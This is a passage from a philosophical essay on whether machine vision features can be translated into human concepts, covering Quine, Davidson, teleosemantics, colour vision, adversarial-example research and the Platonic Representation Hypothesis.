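Willard Van Orman Quine gave a reason to doubt that shared surroundings settle what a term means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask "is this the same gavagai as that?", but would first have to translate the local words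 for "same" and "that", and could adjust those translations to suit any of the readings. Quine's conclusion, which he called the indeterminacy of translation, was that incompatible translation manuals can each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

Machine features raise a more ordinary version of the problem. Suppose a feature has a high value for every photograph of a car. It may respond to wheels, to dark circles near the bottom of the picture or to roads. New pictures, such as a wheel hanging on a wall or a car in a field, can help distinguish these possibilities. But no picture could distinguish Quine's alternatives, because a feature that responds to rabbits and one that responds to undetached rabbit parts would have the same value for every image.

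Quine's problem makes no difference to a translation map, which only has to return the right numbers. It matters more when someone labels the feature with a word, but even then it does little to support the argument for incommensurability. The problem arises between any two speakers, so it cannot show a special gap between people and machines. It also allows too many acceptable translations, whereas premise 3 implies that there are none.

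### Could we recognise an untranslatable scheme?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson, a philosopher who built on Quine's work, argued that the idea of a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense. To treat someone's noises as speech, we need evidence that the speaker has beliefs and is expressing them. We cannot work out those beliefs in any detail without working out what the sentences mean, and we can do that only by assuming that the speaker is right about most ordinary things, which Davidson called the principle of charity. So the evidence that the noises are a language is also evidence that we can translate much of it. If we could translate none of it, we would have no good reason to call it a language.

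Cappelen and Dever doubt that this rules out untranslatable machine content. We might recognise that a system is sorting objects into categories even if none of our categories sort them the same way. The method may also not apply to current AI systems, because it requires beliefs and desires, or rational action, or knowledge, and they may have none of these. The second reply seems right for vision models. Researchers treat a network's activations as representations because the activations carry information about images and affect the output, and researchers can establish both without attributing beliefs to the network.

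The reply still needs some other test for what counts as content. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock says it is snowing, on the grounds that rocks get their meanings from the positions of their quartz crystals. They reject this because nothing about the crystals explains how the rock could have said something true or false. The case for content is much stronger for a network that can tell images with stop signs from images without them, because its states vary with a difference in the world. But we already share that distinction with the network, so its scheme is not wholly untranslatable.

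Kuhn later claimed only that translation partly fails. Davidson's main argument does not address partial failure, but he had a separate argument against it. If we have translated most of a language and a speaker calls the sun a planet, the speaker may mean something different by "planet" or may have a false belief about the sun. Davidson held that no evidence clearly distinguishes a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs, so we can never be sure that we have found a different conceptual scheme.

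A network gives us more evidence than a speaker does. When a model picks the cat as the odd one out, a researcher can check whether its internal representation lacks the distinction between mammals and other animals or only gives it little weight. The result depends on the kind of mapping the researcher allows, but this test is still better than any Davidson's interpreter has.

Partial failure of translation is therefore possible despite Davidson's argument, but it need not be the kind Kuhn described. Kuhn's explanation requires kinds that exclude one another. An image classifier's classes meet this requirement because its training formula gives each picture one correct label, but its internal features can overlap. One dimension of VGG-16 had high values for animals and also for cages and mesh, so it overlaps with the class of manufactured things without containing it. A kind term that did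 this would break the no-overlap principle, but features can overlap, just as a tomato can be both red and round. People can add "animal or mesh" to their vocabulary without giving up any existing concept, so in such a case they can acquire the word or habit of grouping they lack.

### Fazi's radical version

Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, argues for the much stronger conclusion that human abstractions and those of deep learning are incommensurable, in a sense she wants to make more radical than Kuhn's or Feyerabend's. In one of her examples, a person might recognise a handwritten zero because it looks like an upright oval. A network trained on thousands of scans detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels, which it handles as tables of numbers. Fazi claims that people could not have abstracted the network's representations, because sharing an abstraction requires some common experience,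 and people and machines have none.

Fazi applies this to explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. Kuhn distinguished interpreting a term, which means making it intelligible, from translating it, which means finding an equivalent. Fazi thinks that much explainable-AI research, including a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fails to distinguish the two. Researchers who open the black box may find nothing to translate, because no human representation of its contents was ever possible.

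Fazi's warning about translation and interpretation is useful even if one rejects the rest of her argument. The claim that there is no common standard is harder to defend, because researchers can put the same odd-one-out questions to people and networks and score both in the same way. Fazi could reply that this compares only choices, not the underlying abstractions. But she also accepts that comparison is unavoidable, though always partial, which makes her position look closer to Kuhn's than her talk of radical incommensurability suggests. Whether people could have abstracted a given feature also has to be tested case by case, and raters gave recognisable labels to many of VGG-16's dimensions.

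The example of the zero also shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. Every feature of a network is a function of pixel values, and the network's weights specify that function exactly. If stating a feature means specifying its function, mathematics is already a neutral vocabulary for the machine's half of the comparison, though nobody has an equivalent formula for the human half. Fazi anticipates this objection and doubts that writing out the calculation would count as meaningful understanding. That is reasonable, but it changes the premise to the claim that people have no usable concept for some machine features, which may be true of some and false of others.

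### Alien content and what to do about it

Cappelen and Dever are less committed to incommensurability than Fazi. They argue that AI systems could have contents that no human language expresses, and ask how people might deal with such contents. In one of their examples, average lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches sources such as medical records, weather patterns and traffic data, and finds a crucial factor. It identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as sharing this factor. People may have no word for what these have in common, and may not even know what sort of thing to look for.

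This is still a fairly mild case, because the system sorts things into a category and people know what a category is. Cappelen and Dever contrast it with a map-making system that keeps redesigning its methods until we would no longer recognise its maps as maps. Visual features are closer to the mild case, because each one gives every image a value and people can look at the images.

One way to deal with alien content is to build a bridge to corresponding content of our own. A human concept may be enough if it is similar to the machine's or captures part of it, as a verbal description captures part of a painting. Other bridges link different types of content. "Ouch" expresses pain rather than describing it, but a listener who treats it as "I am in pain" will get most of the practical benefit. Cappelen and Dever call the result communication with an asterisk, because the two sides don't strictly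 share content.

The other way is to bring the machine's content into our own language. We could invent a word, "gloobish", for whatever the system has detected when its red light flashes. If "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the light flash", we learn very little from it, as we do from calling a network's feature "feature 212". Cappelen and Dever want the word to mean the property itself, with the machine only helping to fix which property that is. People use words this way when they defer to experts about what a technical term means. It is less clear that they can defer to a machine, because deferring may involve treating the other party as someone who knows.

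### Eklund and Richardson on alien languages

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about languages in general. Matti Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) asks whether reality might have a structure that no human language can present. English sentences such as "Socrates is wise" present the world as objects with properties. An alien language, in Eklund's sense, would have different types of expression or combine them differently, and might present something that is neither an object nor a property.

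Eklund distinguishes describing from presenting to answer the obvious objection that we have just described such a language in English. A sentence presents a piece of reality only if it is true and reflects the structure of what it represents. If "A" meant exactly what "Socrates is wise" means, it would be true whenever that sentence was, but it would not display an object and a property.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that this distinction cannot keep alien languages out of reach. Suppose that angels have a word, "flurg", for something that we cannot present. We can stipulate that our term F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund considers this strategy, called piggybacking, and replies that F would not represent the thing in the way that the angels do. Richardson's answer is to copy the structure as well as the reference. A map $h$ from one system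 of symbols to another preserves structure when

$$h(a\ast b)=h(a)\circ h(b)$$

where $\ast$ and $\circ$ are the two systems' ways of combining symbols. In other words, combining two symbols and then mapping the result gives the same outcome as mapping each symbol and then combining them. (A linear translation map does this for addition, since it turns the sum of two codes into the sum of their translations.) Even the letter A could display the structure of "Socrates is wise" if we let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise.

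Richardson admits that he cannot write down such a map for a truly alien language, because he would have to describe its structure in his own terms. He instead stipulates that F has whatever logical form preserves the relevant structure. He accepts that this may be impossible in practice and claims only that nothing makes it impossible in principle. That may be enough to answer Eklund, but it doesn't provide a translation, which is also the weakness of the proof that a map exists between any two codes that keep the whole image.

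Richardson's paper also proposes locating the difference in the mind rather than in language. He distinguishes indirect understanding, which is knowing that an utterance means a certain thing, from direct understanding, which is entertaining or believing that thing on hearing the utterance. On his account, a language is alien if understanding it directly requires mental resources that human languages do not require, or requires using familiar ones in a fundamentally different way. One of his examples is a language that a listener can understand directly only by forming mental images. If human languages do not require mental images, that language is alien, even though people can form them. People could also understand a language indirectly if they entirely lacked the mental resources needed to understand it directly.

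A similar distinction applies to machine features. Someone may know which images a feature groups together, and may even predict its value for a new image by running the network, without seeing those images as alike. Experiments that try to teach people machine-only concepts (distinctions that a model uses but people have no concept for) provide direct evidence on whether people can learn to see the likeness through practice.

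## Whether either system can be wrong

When most people pick the starfish as the odd one out and a model picks the cat, saying that neither is wrong could mean three things. It could mean that each is accurate about a different property, because people are right about which animals are mammals and the model is right about which pictures have similar colours and textures. It could mean that each representation is useful for what evolution or training shaped it to do. Or it could mean that there is no standard for judging them.

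A system can be useful without being accurate. A rabbit that runs at every rustle is usually running from the wind, but the habit is useful if a needless sprint does it much less harm than failing to flee a fox. A network that counts the leaves in every photograph could be accurate and still serve no purpose. Anyone who says that both systems are accurate can't also claim that there is no standard, because a code has to be accurate about something, and whatever it is accurate about is the standard.

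It is fairly easy to measure how useful a code is, but harder to measure how accurate it is, because we first have to know what it represents. When a unit in a network becomes active for a photograph of a fox, this is an error if the unit represents cats, but not if it represents pointed ears.

### The frog and the pellet

Frogs have nerve cells in the eye that respond strongly when a small dark object moves across their view. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described these cells in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), and philosophers have argued about them ever since. In a pond the object is usually an insect, which the frog eats, but the frog will also snap at a small moving pellet in a laboratory. Most people would say it has mistaken the pellet for a fly.

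The theory that a state represents whatever causes it cannot explain this mistake. Pellets set off the frog's cells just as flies do, so the cells would represent "fly or pellet" and the frog would be right both times. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a related difficulty. A dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all help cause the brain's response, and causation alone doesn't determine which of them the response represents.

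Teleological theories add a standard of correctness based on function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to. Likewise, a state can have the function of indicating food even when there is no food, in which case it is in error.

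Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first such theories in 1984, distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call and the others consume it by responding. The call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery for snapping and swallowing. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was food, so on Millikan's view the cells represent frog food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

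Other teleological theories imply that the frog sees the pellet correctly, even though it isn't food. Karen Neander looked instead at what the cells themselves have the function of responding to. Cells that ignored small, dark, moving things would be defective, whereas cells that respond to a pellet are working as they should. They represent something small, dark and moving, which the pellet is.

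Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot settle this dispute. Where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that evolved to catch one also evolved to catch the other, so both descriptions fit its history equally well. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer this argument and reports an apparent consensus that none is convincing. Even so, if the frog's cells fire when nothing is there, they are wrong under either description.

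### Functions that come from training

A trained network has no evolutionary past, so it is unclear whether its states can have functions. Philosophers discuss this problem using Swampman, a character Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but its internal states have no history of selection, so on Millikan's theory they represent nothing.

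Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. Landau and Keren explain that, on this view, Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. Training a classifier also seems to give its features functions. It changes the weights because the changes reduce errors, so we can say what the resulting features are for.

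The frog's problem arises here too. Suppose that every training photograph of a train also shows rails, and that a feature responding to rails helps the network to output "train". Given a photograph of empty rails, the network again outputs "train". Following Neander, we could say that the feature represents rails and is correct. Millikan's approach would instead look at how later layers use the feature to choose a label, and conclude that it represents trains and is mistaken. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* raises the same doubt about whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

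Researchers have more evidence here than with the frog, since they can alter any activation and see which later layers respond. Landau and Keren recommend such experiments for identifying what a model represents. The experiments would show that the feature responds to rails and feeds the label "train", but both accounts already include that. Frances Egan has also objected that Shea's theory contains an unrecognised pragmatic element, and Shea has replied. If Egan is right, the content of a state depends partly on what the person describing it wants to explain.

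We may not need to settle what the feature represents to find errors, because the label "train" is wrong in either case.

### Bees, people and the colour of a petal

Colour vision provides the best case for two systems that differ and are both correct. People with ordinary colour vision have three types of cone in the eye, which are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths of visible light. Honeybees also have three types of receptor, but theirs are most sensitive to ultraviolet, blue and green. In both species, the response of receptor type $k$ to a surface is roughly

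$$r_k=\int E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,s_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $E(\lambda)$ is the amount of light falling on the surface at wavelength $\lambda$, $R(\lambda)$ is the share that the surface reflects, and $s_k(\lambda)$ is the receptor's sensitivity. Each species reduces the whole curve $R$ to three numbers, and because their sensitivities differ, they lose different information. A marsh marigold looks plain yellow to us. To a bee it has a pattern, because the outer parts of the petals reflect ultraviolet light and the centre absorbs it. Bees in turn miss many differences among reds that are obvious to people.

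An ultraviolet camera confirms that the pattern the bee sees is real, and the reds that people see are real too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a similar example in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). Some animals have four types of colour receptor, and a bird's mating display may depend on a patch of plumage that looks striking to these animals but bland to us. Buckner counts the extra colours as real patterns in the plumage.

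Colour pluralists go further and claim that the petal has several colours at once, and that people perceive one of them and bees another. Mark Kalderon defended this view in *Color Pluralism* (2007).

The main objection to pluralism is that colours exclude one another. Nothing can be yellow all over and blue all over at the same time, so it is hard to see how one surface could have two different colours. Pluralists reply that a colour excludes only other colours in its own family. Yellow excludes blue because both belong to the family that people see, but it does not exclude a colour from the family that bees see.

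This works reasonably well for bees, but less well for differences between people. Viewers with normal colour vision disagree about which light is pure green, with no hint of yellow or blue, and their choices range from about 490 to 520 nanometres. If all of them are right, each must see a separate family of colours, and it becomes hard to misperceive a colour at all. If only some are right, we need a reason to prefer their judgements. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert accept that some normal viewers are wrong and that we may never find out which.

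For bees and people, the safest claim is about reflectance, which we can measure without relying on either visual system. The same approach works for the fox, the starfish and the cat. If the model groups two pictures by background colour, we can measure the backgrounds and check whether they match. A match would show that the model is accurate about the backgrounds, but not that its answer is good.

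### Hoffman's interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies that human perception is accurate even in this limited way. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where the icon for a file may be blue and rectangular even though the file itself is neither. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits that store the file. Hoffman thinks objects in space and time likewise guide our actions without resembling whatever is really there. If he is right, human vision could still be useful, but we could not treat it as an accurate standard that machines fail to meet.

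His main argument rests on a theorem in evolutionary game theory, which he published with Chetan Prakash and others in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). An organism receives one of a limited set of sensations, each of which could come from several states of the world, and each state has a payoff. The theorem compares a "Truth" strategy, which works out the state that most likely caused the sensation and acts on that state's payoff, with a "Fitness-only" strategy, which acts on the expected payoff across all the states that could have caused it.

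In an invented example, an animal has to choose between two ponds. Murky ponds are fresh 40% of the time, with a payoff of 10, brackish 30% of the time and stagnant 30% of the time, each with a payoff of 1. Clear ponds always have a payoff of 6. Truth concludes that the murky pond is most probably fresh, values it at 10 and drinks there. Fitness-only values the murky pond at

$$0.4\times 10+0.3\times 1+0.3\times 1=4.6$$

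and drinks from the clear one. On average it does better.

The theorem counts how often this happens. If $|X|$ is the number of possible sensations, and we consider all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

This is 80% for 11 sensations and 98% for 101. With enough sensations, Truth almost always dies out.

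The result depends heavily on the theorem's definition of Truth as a strategy that keeps only the most probable state. The animal would know more about the pond if it remembered that there was a 60% chance of bad water. An animal that kept all the probabilities would also arrive at 4.6 and choose the clear pond. So the theorem shows that guessing a single state lowers an animal's fitness, which is a much weaker conclusion than that accurate perception lowers it.

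The theorem also treats all payoff functions as equally likely, including those with no relation to the structure of the world. Real payoffs tend to be more regular. For example, two ponds with nearly the same amount of salt are usually about equally good to drink from. Manolo Martínez developed this argument in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), which describes a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's theory.

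Another reply is that perceivers have many goals. Someone may want a stick for a fire one day and for self-defence the next, but the stick looks the same. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated the evolution of perceptual systems that had to serve several independent goals. As the number of goals increased, the difference between an interface and an accurate representation disappeared. This reply seems to me the most relevant for comparing people with models, because a network trained on one fixed set of labels is closer to Hoffman's organism than a person is.

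A more general objection is that Hoffman's argument undermines itself. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at animals and fossils, which on his view are only icons. Hoffman answers that he needs only the abstract mathematics of selection, not the existence of fossils. Even if we accept this, he still has to show that the model describes how perception evolved.

### Predictive features that people do not use

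For machines, the argument about error has centred on adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a network mislabels them. In a well-known case, a network that recognised a panda called it a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. Many researchers saw such failures as flaws in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that networks use real, predictive properties of images that people don't use, and that the small changes reverse those properties.

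They define a feature as any function $f$ that gives an image a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

for some $\rho$ above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

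for some $\gamma$ above zero. A useful feature that fails this test for every $\gamma\ge 0$ is non-robust.

Suppose photographs of cats contain a faint checkerboard pattern, one grey level strong, and photographs of dogs contain its reverse. A feature that measures the pattern gives $+1$ for every cat and $-1$ for every dog, so it predicts the label perfectly. But an attacker who can change each pixel by two grey levels can turn a cat's value into $-1$. Ordinary training would reward the network for using this feature as much as for using ears or a tail.

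To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a training set and altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "deer". In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they gave all images of the same original class the same new class. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

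| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet groups larger photographs into a few broad classes. The version with fixed labels is more surprising, because a network that learned what the pictures visibly showed would have labelled every cat a deer and got almost everything wrong. The actual network must have learned something from the invisible changes that also helped it recognise real deer.

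Eric Wallace objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the new network might only be copying the old one, which had trained on correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that information passes from the old network to the new one, but argued that this information must consist of useful features, because the experiments also worked when the two networks had different architectures.

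Non-robust features may be useful only for a narrow purpose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these features were of little use to networks trained by contrastive learning (the approach behind SimCLR), masked-image modelling or diffusion (a method of generating images). They call the features shortcuts specific to one way of training. But the features are still real, just as the ultraviolet patterns that bees use on petals are real even though most people have no use for them.

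Non-robust features can also mislead on ordinary photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with one trained to resist adversarial changes, using 50,000 unaltered images. Only the resistant network was right on 2,140 images, and only the ordinary one was right on 5,002. When Zhang and colleagues filtered fine detail out of the 2,140 images, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. They conclude that the fine detail had been misleading it. The selection of images may explain part of the improvement, because the ordinary network had got all 2,140 wrong and its score could only rise.

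### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner thinks the debate overlooked a third possibility. A pattern that a network detects may be a real property of the data or random noise, but it may also be an artefact, a systematic pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. In the Doppler effect, for example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn has not changed. This misleads a naive listener, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

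An artefact can therefore be predictive, so the relabelling experiments cannot rule artefacts out. Buckner points out that whether a pattern counts as an unwanted artefact can also depend on the purpose. When we approximate a signal that has a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump, however many waves we add. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, might help someone find the timing of heartbeats in an electrical recording, but it could cause a serious mistake if they used the height of the same curve to set a pacemaker's voltage.

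People have some protection against artefacts in their own vision, partly because they know about many of them. Buckner also considers a deeper reason for trusting human categories, from Nelson Goodman's riddle about the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. All the emeralds examined so far fit "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", so the evidence alone cannot explain why we prefer "green". Quine suggested that evolution gave us a preference for categories that helped our ancestors survive. Non-robust features lack this support, but Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon our inborn sense of similarity where other categories worked better.

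One way Buckner suggests to find artefacts is triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data. A feature that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. By this test, the evidence on non-robust features is mixed. They transfer between different architectures trained on labels, which is some evidence that they are not artefacts, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that they transfer poorly to other kinds of training.

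### Bugs and superposition

Some adversarial examples involve no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still answered correctly. These images fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas images from a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of normal photographs correctly. It had mostly learned to attach the wrong labels to what the pictures visibly showed. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that features explain every adversarial example.

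Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each type is. After attacking a network, they showed the original and altered images to four other networks that differed from it only in their random starts. If the other networks' answers also changed substantially, the attack had probably altered a feature that all the networks used. If those answers hardly changed, the researchers attributed the attack to a bug in the first network. They give no sharp boundary between the two types, but by their loosest cut-off, bugs accounted for 64% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by one part in 255. The share fell to 40% at three parts, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight.

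So each account is right about some attacks, and which one is right depends largely on the strength of the attack. But the test cannot separate real features from Buckner's artefacts, because all five networks will share any artefact that comes from the architecture or the training method.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions in its representation space have to overlap. Raising feature $i$ by an amount $a_i$ also raises feature $j$ by

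$$a_i\,\langle \vec f_i,\vec f_j\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product of the two directions. This interference is usually small. But if 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.05 and an attacker raises each of them by 0.2, the target rises by a full unit.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition. They had to estimate superposition from how well another network could break the activations down into separate features. The results suggest that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples, but not that it is the main one.

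If Gorton and Lewis are right, some adversarial errors are mistakes even by the network's own standard. Suppose a feature normally responds to whiskers, and an attack raises its activation through interference from a hundred unrelated features. The network then registers whiskers when there are none, rather than a subtle property that people cannot see. Gorton and Lewis think this interference could also explain the relabelling results, because the interfering features are themselves useful.

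### Mistaken or only different

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people chose the notion of similarity by which the altered and original images count as the same. This is a good reason not to call a non-robust feature mistaken just because people don't use it, but the label the network gives can still be wrong. In their reply to Wallace, they remark that ordinary training might itself distil features from the people who labelled the data. A classifier is trained to reproduce those people's labels, so a network that calls the altered panda a gibbon is wrong by the same standard that applies to them.

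The word "panda" applies to a picture of a panda whether or not someone has adjusted its pixels. A defender of the network might object that the objective covers only natural photographs and does not settle how altered ones should be labeled. But an unusual input can explain an error without making the answer correct. Similarly, on Millikan's theory, a pellet in a laboratory is an abnormal condition, which explains the frog's error but does not make the pellet food. People can sometimes guess which label a network will give to an adversarial image, but they can know what a picture looks like to a network without agreeing with it.

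How much authority people have depends on the label. If everyone who uses the word "mug" agrees that an object is a mug, a classifier that labels it as something else can hardly be right. "Malignant" is different, because it describes a fact about the tumour that doctors may misjudge from a scan. If a model's label differs from a doctor's, a biopsy or the later course of the disease can show that the doctor was wrong. Even then, we would need to check that the model had not relied on an artefact of one hospital's scanner.

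Similarity judgments usually have no standard of correctness. The people who judged the THINGS objects were not told what should make one of them odd, so they could choose either the starfish or the cat without breaking a rule. The model's choice of the cat differs from most people's, but it is wrong only if someone is using the model to predict what people will say, which makes their answers the standard. If the question had been which of the three animals is not a mammal, the cat would have been the wrong answer.

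## Whether different systems converge on the same representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a good enough model recovers the reality that produced them. If this is right, the disagreement over the fox, the starfish and the cat may be temporary, which would make it matter less.

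If the hypothesis is true and also applies to people, models should become easier to translate into human terms as they improve, even if no one is aiming for that. But most of the evidence comes from comparing machines with other machines, and in 2026 several research groups disputed what it shows.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Every task that a representation has to support rules out some candidates. A code that records only colour is good enough for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, but not for telling tomatoes from red balls. If $R_i$ is the set of representations good enough for task $i$, then the set good enough for $N$ tasks is

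$$R_1\cap R_2\cap\dots\cap R_N$$

which can shrink but never grow as we add tasks. Networks that serve many purposes should therefore have fewer options and more in common. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) puts the emphasis on variety, arguing that convergence can occur as long as the tasks between them cover the structure of the data.

Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 vision models provides some evidence for this premise. They gave each model a universality score, which measures how consistently its dimensions recur in the other models. The set included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a single task, such as removing noise or classifying objects. Groups of these networks had average scores between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. The narrow range of training images may explain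 part of the gap.

A second premise is that larger networks are more likely to converge. If an objective has a best representation, two large networks can both get close to it, while two small ones may be unable to compute it and may fall short in different ways. For networks with different objectives, the argument also assumes that their best representations are similar. The 162 models give the premise little support, because universality was almost uncorrelated with the number of parameters (0.08) and with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs (−0.04).

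The remaining premise is that training favours simple solutions. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but in practice networks tend to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with network size. The argument needs this premise or a similar one because tasks alone do not determine a single representation. For example, if we stretch a network's representation and adjust the next layer to undo the stretch, the network's outputs stay the same.

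Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, demonstrated the problem with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs matched in neighbours or distances by their criteria, however large the training sample. With the penalty, the runs matched reliably when trained on about 4,000 or more examples. However, in image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, so the linear case may exaggerate the difficulty.

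### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared the representations of 78 vision models. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each could do well, and found that representations were more similar within the more capable groups.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared vision models with language models trained only on text. The vision models received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and the language models received the captions. The score for each pair of models was the average fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. CLIP models agreed most with the language models, as expected from their training on captions, and agreed less after further training on ImageNet labels.

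The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They based the hypothesis on the upward trend in scores, so it matters whether newer models have continued it.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their average. Agreement with vision had levelled off. The old trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

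### Scores that unrelated systems would reach

A similarity score means little unless it is compared with a null baseline, the score two unrelated representations would reach by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for many measures this baseline rises with model size, which could produce a trend like the one Huh and colleagues reported.

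Part of the problem is width, the number of units in a layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two systems' full patterns of similarity, has an expected value under random pairing of

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, and $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the two codes vary. For two tables of independent random numbers covering 1,024 images, this comes to about 0.11 if each code has 128 numbers and about 0.50 if it has 1,024. The baseline grows roughly in proportion to width divided by sample size, as long as the width is much the smaller of the two. Real codes vary along fewer effective dimensions than random ones, so their baselines are lower, but they still tend to rise with width.

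Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. If an unrelated pair has a 5% chance of exceeding some value, the highest score from 20 independent pairs has a 64% chance of exceeding it. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the pairs aren't independent and the real inflation is smaller, but deeper models still have more pairs that could produce a high score by chance.

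Neighbour overlap largely avoids the width problem. With $n$ items paired at random, each of an item's $k$ neighbours in one space has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is 10/1023, or about 1%, however wide the models are.

Gröger and colleagues correct any measure for both effects by shuffling:

1. Calculate the score for the true pairs of pictures and captions. If the reported figure will be the maximum over all pairs of layers, calculate that maximum.
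2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, then calculate the same maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for instance 200.
4. Put the true score in with the shuffled ones and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$.
5. Rescale the true score $s$ so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

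$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

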